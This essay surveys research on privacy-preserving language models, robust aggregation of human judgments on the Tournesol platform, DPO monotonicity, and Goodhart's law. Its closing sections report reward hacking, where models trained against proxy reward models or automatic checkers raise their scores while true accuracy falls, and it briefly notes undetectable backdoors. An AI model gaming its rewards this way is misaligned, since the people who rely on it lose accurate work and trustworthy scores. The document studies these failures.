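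Google has since measured how much accuracy a real language model loses when it is trained to protect privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start, on a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. Each update used about 518,000 sequences of text, because large batches dilute the noise. When the researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of passages from about a million training samples, it never continued with the original text or anything close to it. All the non-private Gemma models they tested did so at a detectable rate. But on a set of trivia questions, the private model scored 11%, compared with 40% for a non-private Gemma of the same size and 6% for a version of GPT-2 from 2019. The researchers put the overall gap at roughly five years of progress. Despite this large loss of accuracy, the model is still useful for research.

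Some of the loss consists of false statements. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles that included AI topics newer than its original training data. They then had it write articles on those topics and checked its claims against the originals. Without privacy, 37.7% of the claims were correct. At ε = 16, 33.8% were correct, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. At ε = 8, 31.6% were correct, slightly below the 32.9% for the model before fine-tuning. A privately trained model learned a fact only if it occurred several times, as expected from a method designed to hide information that occurs only once.

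### What a privacy label leaves out

The definition protects whatever unit distinguishes D from D′, which in practice is often not a person. VaultGemma's guarantee, with ε at most 2, covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. For a secret that appears in seven sequences, the simplest calculation multiplies ε by seven, which raises the factor e^ε from about 7 to 1.2 million. More careful accounting gives a smaller factor, but the protection still weakens with every repetition.

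*User-level* privacy counts everything one person contributed as a single unit, so a person with many records gets the same protection as a person with few. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) tests it on language models. User-level privacy does not cover what other people's data reveals about someone. Parents discuss a child's illness by email, and police identified the Golden State Killer, a serial murderer in California, through relatives' DNA records although they had no such record for him. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) applied user-level privacy to emails from the Enron company, but left out received and forwarded messages because records with several authors are harder to protect. El Mhamdi and his co-authors want more research on *correlated* differential privacy, which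 would account for such links between people.

Many companies and researchers apply privacy protections only when they fine-tune a model that has already been trained. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026), for example, fine-tunes a code-completion model on a customer's code with differential privacy. This protects the customer, but not the people whose text went into the original model, which may already have memorised their details. The VaultGemma researchers warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. Federated learning, which leaves the data on users' phones and collects only gradients, does not solve the problem either, because the model can still memorise what users typed.

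The standard guarantee is stricter than many applications need. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that private training protects against somebody who has the model's parameters, while users of a deployed model see only its answers. A company that keeps its parameters secret might need less noise. The stricter guarantee is the relevant one for models that anyone can download, such as VaultGemma.

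### Finding out who is speaking

The bound for liars depends on the server not knowing which users are honest. If the server in the example learned that the two users who sent +1 were honest, it would know that the honest users' mean was −0.5.

Developers already use some knowledge of this kind when they choose their data. Google trained VaultGemma on web documents, code and science articles. It filtered out certain personal information and sampled some sources more heavily than others, depending on their quality. Other researchers start from public collections such as the Common Pile, but a licence to use a text does not make it true. Curation can reduce the share of false text, and therefore the theorem's figure, but it does not remove the problem while anyone can publish a web page. Synthetic data come from models that learned from people's writing and may repeat its falsehoods. Recommenders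 have even less choice of data because they need to know what their users do.

The impossibility paper therefore proposes certifying the people who supply data. The best certificate would be a *proof of personhood*, a digital identifier that each person can have only once. Suppose 9,000 honest people share a platform with 1,000 fake accounts run by ten people. Without proof of personhood, f/(N − f) is 1,000/9,000, so the smallest guaranteed error is 11% of the radius. If each of the ten can have only one account, the error falls to 0.11%. Existing methods only approximate proof of personhood, mostly through networks of people who vouch for one another, as in Solidago. Proof of personhood would also help user-level privacy, because a developer has to know which records come from the same person to protect them together. But a register that links everything people write to their identities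 would attract attackers, and the certificate would not stop people from selling their accounts.

Honest users write plenty of hate speech and misinformation, so even a perfect average of their data would be a poor guide to what a model should say. The paper calls for large, secure, public datasets of human judgments about what algorithms should repeat and promote, and names Tournesol as a start.

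It recommends that regulators adopt a *presumption of non-compliance*, which means assuming that a large model breaks data protection and discrimination law until its developer proves otherwise, much as a drug company has to prove that a medicine is safe before selling it. Independent, well-funded agencies would certify models, and large-scale commercial deployment would stop in the meantime. Testing the finished model would not be enough, partly because whoever trains a model can plant backdoors that no feasible test will find.

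The theorems support putting the burden of proof on developers, who know how they trained their models and on whose data. They give less support to a general ban, since they establish a trade-off but not how much error or leakage is acceptable, which an agency would have to decide. If Google submitted VaultGemma's ε of 2, for instance, the agency would have to decide whether that protects people enough, given that the guarantee applies to each 1,024-token sequence separately.

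## Learning people's judgments and combining them securely

El Mhamdi and his co-authors want a public dataset of human judgments. Before that dataset can guide a recommender, an algorithm has to turn each person's judgments into scores, then combine the scores of people who disagree, some of whom may be lying. This is Charlie's role in Hoang's roadmap, and Tournesol is the group's attempt to do it with real users.

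### Scores from comparisons

Tournesol asks users to pick two videos and say which one they would recommend more widely. Hoang and colleagues accept that comparing videos takes more effort than clicking a like button, so some users may leave, but they hope it leads to more thoughtful judgments.

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the *Bradley-Terry model*, published in 1952. It gives each item y a score s_y and assumes that a person prefers y to z with probability

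P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_y − s_z)))

With equal scores the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 makes it 73%, and a lead of 3 makes it 95%. The algorithm finds the scores that make the person's recorded choices most probable, with a small penalty on large scores so that a single comparison cannot push a score to infinity. The model can handle inconsistent preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

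*Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) extends the model to comparisons in which people also rate how strongly they prefer one item. Tournesol's users move a slider between −10 and 10, which the software rescales to c, between −1 and 1. The probability of answering c is proportional to f(c) · e^(c(s_y − s_z)), where f describes how people answer when two items are equally good. If c can only be −1 or 1, this is the original model. Tournesol assumes that all values of c are equally likely for equally good videos, and its penalty is 0.01 times the square of each score. A single comparison then puts two videos about 1.7 points apart at half strength and 10 points apart at full strength.

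Developers of language models use the same formula to make a model prefer the answers that people prefer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, they fit a scoring function to people's comparisons and then train the model to write answers that score highly. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does without a separate scoring function and computes the score from the model itself:

s_y = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a term shared by all answers to the same prompt

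Here π(y) is the probability that the model writes answer y, π_ref(y) is the same probability for a reference model (usually the model before this training), and β is a constant. The shared term cancels when the algorithm subtracts one score from another, so the algorithm never has to compute it.

### When a preferred answer loses score

If someone says they prefer y to z, the score of y should not fall and the score of z should not rise. An algorithm that guarantees this is *monotone*. The generalised Bradley-Terry model is monotone, but DPO is not.

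The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two answers' scores, so training can reduce the loss while making both answers less likely. Suppose a model gives y and z a probability of 10% each, and training changes these to 5% and 1%. The model now favours y over z by five to one, but it writes y half as often as before. The other 14 percentage points have gone to answers that nobody compared.

Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, looked for this effect in six Llama models with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters, half of them base models and half already trained to follow instructions. After each training step, the researchers checked how the scores of the preferred and rejected answers had changed. Either score could rise or fall. The base models tended to behave better than the instruction-trained ones, though not reliably.

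The same paper gives a condition for when this happens. Suppose training takes one small step on a single comparison. The score of y rises if

‖∇s_y‖² > ∇s_y · ∇s_z

where ∇s_y is the gradient of y's score with respect to the model's parameters. The condition can fail when two answers have much in common and the rejected one has more of it. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, give an example with a linear model, so neural networks are not to blame. In terms of videos, suppose that a has one minute of advertising, b has two, and a user prefers a. The model concludes that advertising is bad and lowers its weight from 0 to, say, −0.5 per minute. The score of b falls to −1, but the score of a also falls, to −0.5. A third video without advertising stays at 0 and overtakes a.

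The model's conclusion is arguably sensible, since somebody who prefers less advertising may well prefer none. But a user who wanted to help *a* would have done better to say nothing. Fageot and colleagues worry that people who notice this will withhold their judgments or report them tactically.

What Bareilles and colleagues could prove for DPO is *local pairwise monotonicity*. If a trained model sits at a minimum of its loss and one adds a comparison in favour of y with a very small weight, then the gap s_y − s_z does not shrink. To first order, the gap changes by

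−ε · ℓ′ · (∇s_y − ∇s_z)ᵀ H⁻¹ (∇s_y − ∇s_z)

where ε is the weight of the new comparison, ℓ′ is the slope of its loss, and H describes how the total loss curves around the minimum. The slope is negative because a wider gap always reduces the DPO loss. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, the rest of the expression is positive, so the gap grows. The theorem therefore excludes variants of DPO that aim for a gap of a fixed size, because another comparison in favour of y can then narrow a gap that is already wider. The guarantee also says nothing about a model that has not reached such a minimum, and a network with billions of parameters may never reach one.

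For models with a convex loss, such as linear ones, the researchers proved the result for comparisons of any weight, but it still concerns only the gap. To guarantee that y's own score rises, they need a condition on a matrix with one row for every possible answer to a prompt, and they think it highly unlikely that any language model meets that condition.

The standard Bradley-Terry models are monotone partly because they don't generalise. A video that nobody has compared gets a score of 0, even if it closely resembles one that everybody loves. Fageot and colleagues found a class of linear models that generalise and are still monotone. In the simplest one, a video's score is the sum of a score for its channel and a score of its own. When a user prefers a video from one channel to a video from another, the first channel's score rises, and so do the scores of its other videos. If both videos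 are from the same channel, the channel's score cancels out and only the videos' own scores change.

More generally, the theorem covers *diffusion embeddings*, which are descriptions of the items that make a preference spread like heat. A comparison moves heat from the rejected item to the preferred one, and some of it flows on to similar items. In tests on synthetic data, good diffusion embeddings made the scores more accurate than the standard model's, especially when there were few comparisons. Neither the advertising example nor language models use diffusion embeddings.

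### Voters who gain by lying

Two theorems limit how well any rule can merge different people's preferences. Arrow's theorem states that with at least three options, only a dictatorship can turn every set of rankings into a group ranking that respects unanimous preferences and orders any two options solely by how people rank those two. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem states that if a voting rule is not a dictatorship, does not use chance, and can elect at least three different winners, a voter can sometimes gain by lying. Hoang responds that one should not ask too much of a voting rule.

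A rule is *strategyproof* if no voter can get a result they like better by misreporting what they want. Such rules exist when people vote on a single number and each wants the result to be as close as possible to the number they prefer. Suppose five people want a video's score to be 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9. If the platform uses the average, which is 4.6, the person who wants 7 can report 19 and get exactly 7. If it uses the median, which is 4, reporting 19 changes nothing, and reporting less than 4 moves the result further from 7.

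Many decisions involve several numbers at once, such as how much weight a recommender should give to reliability, entertainment and length. The geometric median, one of the robust rules for merging gradients, seems a natural way to combine people's votes on such decisions. It works like a tug-of-war in which every voter pulls the result towards their own vote with the same force. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) notes that moving a vote directly away from the geometric median doesn't change the result, so voters gain nothing from this kind of exaggeration.

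A voter can still gain by pulling in a different direction. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three voters in a plane, one of them so far to the right that he always pulls rightwards. Three equal pulls cancel only if they are 120° apart, so the result must lie on a fixed line through the second voter's point. The third voter can slide the result along this line by changing her vote. If she votes honestly, the line from the result to her target meets the fixed line at 60°. By lying, she can move the result to the point on the fixed line nearest her target, which is about 13% closer. The paper expresses her gain as the honest distance divided by the distance after lying, a factor of 1.15.

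They also proved that there is no upper limit to this factor. It can be as large as one likes if the other voters disagree almost entirely along one line, though the liar's target then has to be in a very particular place. For a large number of voters whose points are independent draws from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, they did find a limit. It depends on H, the matrix that describes how sharply the average distance to the voters curves around the median. With high probability, the gain is at most about

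1 + SKEW(H), where SKEW(H) = max over unit vectors u of ‖Hu‖ / (uᵀHu) − 1

If the curvature is the same in every direction, SKEW(H) is 0 and voters gain nothing by lying. If it is four times as strong in one direction as in another, the limit is between 1.25 and 4. The researchers also simulated 5,000 colluding voters among about half a million, and the colluders gained more when the population was more polarised.

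A voter who lies does best by reporting an opinion that is closer than their real one to the line along which the others already disagree. If everybody does this, the reported opinions become more polarised than the real ones, which increases the reward for lying again. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest rescaling the space so that pulls along the polarised direction count for less, but they don't know how to compute the right rescaling in general.

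Taking the median of each coordinate separately is strategyproof for individual voters, although groups can still gain by colluding. It can also give absurd results. If three people each want to spend the whole budget on a different project, the median for every project is zero, so none is funded. The geometric median would give each project a third of the budget.

### A limit on each voter's influence

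Tournesol combines the votes on each video separately, so it can use rules for single numbers, such as the median. But hardly anyone has rated most videos. A troll farm can choose a video that no honest user has scored and set its median to whatever it wants, so rules that rely on an honest majority don't protect such videos.

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) limits how much damage each voter can do. A voting rule is *L-Lipschitz resilient* if removing any one voter changes every score by at most L, whatever that voter and everyone else reported. If voters have different voting rights, the limit is L times the voter's right. F malicious voters with full rights can move a score by at most F · L, even if they are the majority.

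Neither the mean nor the median has this property. The *quadratically regularised median* does. It is the number z that minimises

z² / (2L) + Σ |z − xₙ|

where the xₙ are the votes. Each voter pulls z towards their vote with a force of 1, and the first term acts like a spring that pulls it back towards 0 with a force of z/L. For L = 1, three voters at 10 pull with a total force of 3, and the spring balances this at z = 3. A fourth voter at −1,000 pulls the other way with a force of only 1, so z moves to 2.

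| Votes | Mean | Median | Regularised median, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 10, 10, 10, −1,000 | −242.5 | 10 | 2 |
| −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1 |
| 10, ten times | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The ordinary median does better in the second row, because the three honest voters outnumber the liar. It fails in the third row, where there are no honest voters. The drawback of this security is that three people who sincerely think a video deserves 10 can raise its score only to 3. It takes ten such people to reach 10, and it would take a hundred with Tournesol's limit of L = 0.1.

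The regularised median is also strategyproof for voters who care only about one video's score. A voter whose true value is above the result already pulls it up as strongly as possible. Reporting a higher number would not raise the result further, and reporting a number below the result would move it further from the voter's true value.

### Putting voters on the same scale

A 5 from John may not mean the same as a 5 from Jane. In standard utility theory, a person's scores carry the same information if one multiplies them all by a positive number or adds a constant to them all. When everybody rates everything, one can rescale each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 before merging them. When people rate different videos, this fails because somebody who has seen only good videos would give the worst of them a 0. Allouah and colleagues proved that, under reasonable conditions on the merging rule,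 no adjustment that looks at one voter at a time works in this case.

The algorithm *Mehestan* compares pairs of voters using the videos both have rated. The paper gives an example with four videos whose true scores are −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half of the voters rate the first three videos and the other half rate the last three, with each half using its own scale.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
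| First half: reported | −3 | −2 | 0 | – |
| stretched to 0–1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | – |
| shifted down by 1/6 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 5/6 | – |
| Second half: reported | – | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| stretched to 0–1 | – | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| shifted up by 1/6 | – | 1/6 | 5/6 | 7/6 |

After stretching, the gap between B and C is 2/3 for both halves, so neither needs further stretching. The second half's scores for B and C are each 1/3 lower than the first half's, so the algorithm moves both halves to the midpoint. They now agree on B and C, and the gaps between the four videos are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1, as in the true scores. Finally, Mehestan takes the regularised median for each video.

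A liar could try to distort other people's scales instead of voting on a video. Mehestan therefore computes the stretching and shifting factors with a Lipschitz-resilient average, which clips extreme values but allows a wider range as more voters take part. The designers divided the allowed influence among the steps in advance, giving each of these operations, including the final median, a limit of L/7. The proof shows that one voter's effects across all the steps add up to at most L.

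The paper also proves that Mehestan recovers the true scores, up to a change of scale, if all voters agree on them, any two voters have rated at least two videos in common and given them different scores, and every video has more than

N₀ = (8/L) · (largest gap between true scores / smallest nonzero gap)²

voters. In the example, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so with L = 0.1 each video would need more than 1,280 voters. Halving L doubles this number. Allouah and colleagues don't know whether a better algorithm could manage with fewer. They conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient algorithm can always recover preferences that only a majority share.

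In simulations with 150 honest voters and 300 items, setting L = 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest and helped a great deal when some voters were malicious. But when voters rated very few items each, Mehestan did worse than simply stretching everyone's scores and taking the median, probably because too few voters had rated the same items.

### Solidago on Tournesol

VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations* reports that Hoang and a few friends spent a year building Tournesol in their spare time and founded a nonprofit association to support it in April 2021. Since September 2023, Solidago has computed the platform's scores in six steps:

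1. *Trust.* An approved email address gives users their starting trust, and vouches add to it.
2. *Voting rights.* Trusted users get a vote in proportion to their trust, and everyone else shares a small allowance. Comparisons that a user keeps private count half, since outsiders cannot audit them.
3. *Preferences.* The generalised Bradley-Terry model turns each user's comparisons into scores, with a margin of uncertainty.
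4. *Scaling.* A version of Mehestan puts the scores on a common scale. It takes up to 100 of the most active users with a trust of at least 0.1 as a reference and fits everybody else to them.
5. *Aggregation.* For each video, the software merges the users' scores with a regularised quantile, a relative of the regularised median.
6. *Display.* The formula 100x/√(1 + x²) converts the result x into a number between −100 and 100. Tournesol recommends only videos that score at least 20.

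The first step uses an algorithm called LipschiTrust. In every round, it sets a user's trust to their starting trust plus 0.8 times whatever their vouchers pass on, capped at 1. The cap stops popular users from accumulating trust and handing it out to others. Because of the 0.8 factor, one user's vouches can create at most four units of trust. The people that user vouches for receive at most 0.8 units in total and pass on at most 0.8 times that, and so on, which gives 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4.

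Fake accounts that nobody vouches for have no trust, but they still get part of the allowance in the second step. For each video, the allowance is 2 votes plus 10% of the total trust of the people who rated it. If a thousand such accounts rate a video that nobody else has rated, they share 2 votes and get 0.002 each. With L = 0.1, they can raise the score to at most 0.2, which the website displays as 19.6, just short of the 20 needed for a recommendation. This limit holds however the scaling step treats their scores.

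The result changes if one fully trusted user joins the attack and vouches for the fake accounts. The attackers can then have up to 5 units of trust between them, which raises the allowance to 2.5. With 7.5 votes, the theorems no longer rule out a displayed score of 60. Honest users can bring the video's score back down, but only if they notice the video.

The designers also built several judgments of their own into the software. Since people mostly rate videos they like, an average rated video is probably better than a random one. The software therefore shifts the scores so that about 15% of them fall below zero, the score of an unrated video. In the fifth step, Tournesol uses the 20% quantile, roughly the level that four-fifths of the voters' scores match or exceed. A video that half the users love and half hate therefore ranks below one that nearly everybody finds good. To see the effect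 of this choice, Hoang and colleagues varied the quantile for 484 videos with at least 100 comparisons from at least 10 contributors. The videos that lost most were political or dealt with divisive topics such as eating meat.

The evidence that the whole pipeline works is thin. The test of its resistance to attack used 30 simulated users and 50 videos, with attackers who rated everything the opposite way from honest users. A cleverer attacker might concentrate on a few videos. In another simulation, the scores became less accurate when users preferred to rate good videos, especially if a strict limit on influence kept Mehestan from correcting their scales. The real platform has no true scores to compare with. Some active users told the developers that the new scores reflected their judgments better, but nobody has surveyed users systematically.

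In September 2024, Tournesol had over 10,000 active users, who had made more than 190,000 comparisons of over 35,000 videos. The average video had appeared in about 11 comparisons, far too few for Mehestan's guarantee of recovering the true scores. The project was still running on a small scale in 2026. Tournesol's Firefox extension, which displays its recommendations on YouTube's home page, had 1,707 users in May 2026. Tournesol updated that extension the same month and had released a new version of its Chrome extension in November 2025.

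### Whose judgments count

All trust on Tournesol begins with a list of approved email domains, chosen by the association that runs the platform. The list includes the World Health Organization's domain, for example, but not Proton Mail's, because anyone can open many Proton Mail accounts. Somebody without an approved address can gain trust only through a chain of vouches that starts with someone who has one. This favours people who work or study at recognised institutions. The theorems hold for any starting list, so they don't establish whether the list is fair. With a proof of personhood, the association could replace the list with a rule of one vote per person, but it would still set L, the quantile and the threshold for recommendations. The code and a large part of the data are public, so outsiders can at least check the effects of these choices.

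Limiting each person's influence also doesn't make the participants representative. Hoang and colleagues suspect large biases among Tournesol's contributors. Suppose a group makes up half of the public but only a tenth of the voters, and its members all hate a video that every other voter loves. The 20% quantile of the voters' scores is then high, but it would be low if the group had voted in proportion to its size.

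One remedy is to use the votes of similar contributors to predict how absent people would have voted, and to give more weight to contributors from under-represented groups. But attackers would then claim to belong to those groups. Another is *liquid democracy*, which lets inactive users delegate their votes to someone they trust. Tournesol has adopted neither remedy. Companies that train language models have a related problem, because the people who compare answers for them are often hired annotators. Bareilles and colleagues warn against using judgments collected in inhumane conditions, and say that most such data are collected this way today.

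Perhaps a recommender should not follow people's preferences, even when it has a representative sample of them. The Mozilla Foundation found that YouTube users watch videos they do not want the site to recommend again, such as guilty pleasures, clickbait and videos they opened by accident. Hoang wants algorithms to learn people's volitions instead, meaning what they would want on reflection. Tournesol's question about what to recommend more widely is a step toward this, since people can answer it without revealing what they watch.

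Hoang and colleagues propose to go further by learning how quick judgments differ from careful ones and correcting for the difference. Tournesol's data may allow this, because some users compare two videos only on the main question, while others also compare them on every detailed criterion, which probably takes more thought. Hoang and colleagues cite research in which more reflective judgments were less biased against outsiders. But the users who fill in every criterion may simply be different people, so a fair test would have to compare quick and careful judgments by the same person. Even then, a careful judgment only approximates a volition, because an extra minute of thought doesn't give someone the much greater knowledge that the definition of a volition assumes.

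Researchers could check part of such a prediction by giving a random group of users more information and time and seeing whether their judgments change as the algorithm predicted. No experiment can check the rest, because nobody becomes the fully informed person whose wishes the algorithm is supposed to predict. Volition learning also conflicts with monotonicity. An algorithm that corrects for hasty choices may be right to lower the score of a video that a user has just said they prefer, but the user could not easily tell this from a fault or manipulation.

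## When optimising an imperfect measure causes harm

Even careful judgments only approximate what people would want on reflection, so the rewards Bob computes from them will be somewhat wrong. Alice, the algorithm that acts, looks for whatever earns the most reward, including things Bob overrates. The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

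In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out when optimising an imperfect measure causes harm and how bad the harm can be. According to a footnote, the paper stalled while one of them worked at Google, because it named YouTube as an example.

### Measure, goal and discrepancy

Suppose a platform has many candidate recommenders. Each has a true value G, the goal, which nobody can compute, and a score M on some test, the measure. The *discrepancy* ξ is the difference between them:

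M = G + ξ

If ξ is independent of G and its standard deviation is ε times that of G, the correlation between measure and goal over all candidates is

ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²)

A correlation close to 1 looks reassuring, but the platform will deploy only a candidate with a very high score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang therefore studied ρ_α, the correlation among the top fraction α of candidates, as α shrinks towards zero. They distinguish three forms of Goodhart's law:

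- *weak*, where ρ_α is close to zero and further selection is useless,
- *strong*, where ρ_α is negative and further selection harms the goal, and
- *infinite*, where the average goal among the selected candidates falls without limit.

### Why the tail decides

A candidate can get an extreme score because it is extremely good or because the test greatly overrates it. Which is more likely depends on the *tails* of the distributions of quality and error, meaning how quickly large values become rare. Normal distributions have thin tails, while *power laws*, whose density is proportional to x^(−β), have thick ones. If the errors follow a power law, enormous errors are rare but do occur.

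If goal and discrepancy are both normal, ρ_α tends to zero extremely slowly, and the average goal keeps rising.

The weak form appears when errors are exponential and the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Exponential errors are memoryless, meaning that if an error exceeds a given size, the expected excess is the same whatever that size is. Once the cut-off is above 1, how far a candidate exceeds it is therefore unrelated to its goal. If errors average 0.1, the average goal levels off at 0.90.

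Power-law errors produce the strong form. An error that exceeds x has an expected value of x + x/(β − 2), so the larger x is, the further the error exceeds it on average. Bad candidates need larger errors than good ones to reach the cut-off, so those that reach it tend to rank above the good ones. The table shows the effect for β = 3.5 and a smallest error of 0.1, which give a correlation of 0.89 over all candidates.

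| Candidates selected | Average goal |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.90 |
| Top 0.14% | 0.64 |
| Top 0.0009% | 0.52 |

Picking the best nine in a million is hardly better than picking at random.

If the goal also follows a power law, the outcome depends on whether the goal or the discrepancy has the thicker tail. When the goal's tail is thicker, most candidates with extreme scores are extremely good, and ρ_α tends to 1. When the discrepancy's tail is thicker, ρ_α becomes negative.

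For the infinite form, El-Mhamdi and Hoang let the discrepancy depend on the goal. In their example, the discrepancy averages zero and has the same small variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is thickest where the goal's value is lowest. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore yields increasingly bad candidates. Checking the mean and variance of the discrepancy at each value of the goal would not reveal the problem.

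### How selective is too selective

El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that, for independent errors with thick tails, trouble can start when α is about as small as ε. As a rule of thumb, they suggest selecting a fraction no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. This means keeping at least the top 49% at a correlation of 0.9, and at least about the top 14% at 0.99. Selecting only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

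The rule can be far too cautious. In the table's example it sets the limit at 52%, but the average goal improves until selection narrows to about the top 10%. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, where goal and discrepancy both followed power laws and ε was 1/256, the strong form appeared only when selecting about one candidate in four million. For normal errors, the correlation stays usefully positive down to roughly α = exp(−1/(2ε²)), which is 12% at a correlation of 0.9 and one in 50 billion at 0.99. A platform that knows only the correlation can't tell which limit applies, and an ordinary sample contains too few extreme errors to show which one does.

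### A recommender that changes its users

Errors may become thick-tailed when an algorithm changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender that shows a user numbers. The user's taste starts at 0.2 and drifts towards the average of the numbers shown. After each recommendation the user asks for a larger or smaller number, and in round t the algorithm shifts its recommendation in that direction by ω/t, where the designer chooses ω. The score over 100 rounds is higher when recommendations are close to the user's current taste.

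The designer's test gives the user's original taste the weight of 50 past recommendations. Its true weight is 5, so the test underestimates how easily users get hooked. Over 100,000 random values of ω, the correlation between test score and true score was 0.8. Yet the ω with the best test score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best true score was 56,539. Tests on historical data have the same flaw, because the people in the data cannot react to the new algorithm.

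El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider this compelling evidence about real platforms. The scoring formula probably also contributes to the result. A perfect match in one round earns 100,000 points, more than the best setting earned in all 100 rounds, so a total can depend on one or two near-exact hits.

### When errors depend on the goal

Independence is a doubtful assumption for a recommender, since a test that counts viewing time overrates videos because they are addictive. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption in two cases in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

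In the first, goal and discrepancy are normal with variances a and b, where a > b, and covariance c. Above a high cut-off m, the average goal is about

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, this is 0.8m if they are independent, 0.71m if c = 0.25, and m if c = −0.25. The goal rises in all three cases, though dependence changes how fast. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case *benign*, where the correlation tends to zero while the goal goes to its maximum. They reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum. By that definition, the power-law table above shows only a weak effect, since the average goal falls back to 0.5, not to 0.

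In the second case, the goal is exponentially distributed and the discrepancy follows a power law, with its largest values where the goal is low. The average goal among candidates that score above a cut-off m then shrinks to zero like (η/m)^(β−1), where η is the smallest error. Majka and El-Mhamdi stress that a thinner tail (a larger β) makes this average fall faster, the reverse of what the independent case suggests. But with a thinner tail, fewer candidates pass the same cut-off. The share that passes is also about (η/m)^(β−1), so the average goal among the top fraction α is about α for any β, and the damage comes from the link between large errors and low values of the goal.

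### Rewards for language models

The best evidence on over-optimisation comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the scoring function is called a *reward model*. To measure the harm, researchers usually substitute a large *gold* reward model for human judges. They train a smaller *proxy* on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimise a language model against the proxy, whose mistakes it can exploit. In the classic 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the gold reward first rose with the square root of the language model's drift from its starting point, then stalled or fell.

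They measured drift with the *KL divergence*, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new model's answers. Here π and π₀ are the probabilities of an answer under the new model and the reference model.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which adds a constant to the true reward is wrong but harmless, because it still ranks all answers correctly. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can rise steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then recover as the proxy is optimised. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that when a model was trained for legal reasoning, its proxy reward climbed while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers also grew by 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. In a check on 84 examples early in training, accuracy fell from 50%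 to 33% while the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a model should drift for a given amount of preference data. In their theory, true rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and the average gain is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. With p = 1, a thousand comparisons limit the gain to 3.9σ and a million to 5.4σ, however hard one optimises. The permitted drift should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data.

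In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best gain followed √(log M) closely, though for the smallest proxy log M fitted almost as well. The theory explains why gains stall but not why they reverse, because its proxy is the exact expected reward given the data, and maximising that never lowers the true reward on average.

### Penalties for drifting

The usual precaution is to reduce the reward by a multiple of the KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this can fail when the reward has a heavy tail.

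Suppose the reference model earns a reward above t with probability 1/t³, and training raises the chance of a reward above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵. This adds at least 10 to the average reward but only about 0.0003 to the KL divergence, because the model behaves differently in just one answer in 100,000. If the reference model's chance of exceeding t were e^(−t), raising the chance of a reward above a million to 10⁻⁵ would add about 10 to the divergence. When the huge rewards are errors, the model can therefore earn an arbitrarily high average reward, at almost no penalty, without becoming more useful. If errors are instead thin-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then usefulness grows without bound as developers relax the penalty.

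Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their rewards mostly had thin tails. They also searched for text that would fool the larger model. Using the most effective text they found in 1% of answers would have required about 13 units of KL divergence for a gain of about 0.02 in reward. But they doubt that real errors are independent of usefulness, and they expect that future rewards may have thicker tails.

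Thin tails do not prevent every failure. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β the weight of the penalty, and then rescales. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows that answers with equal rewards therefore keep their relative odds. Suppose 8% of the reference model's answers are correct, 2% are wrong but pass an automatic checker, and the checker rejects the rest. With a weak penalty, the trained model gives almost only accepted answers, so wrong answers that pass rise from 2% of the total to nearly 20%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) adds that a tight KL limit guarantees that such exploits stay rare if they were already rare in the reference model.

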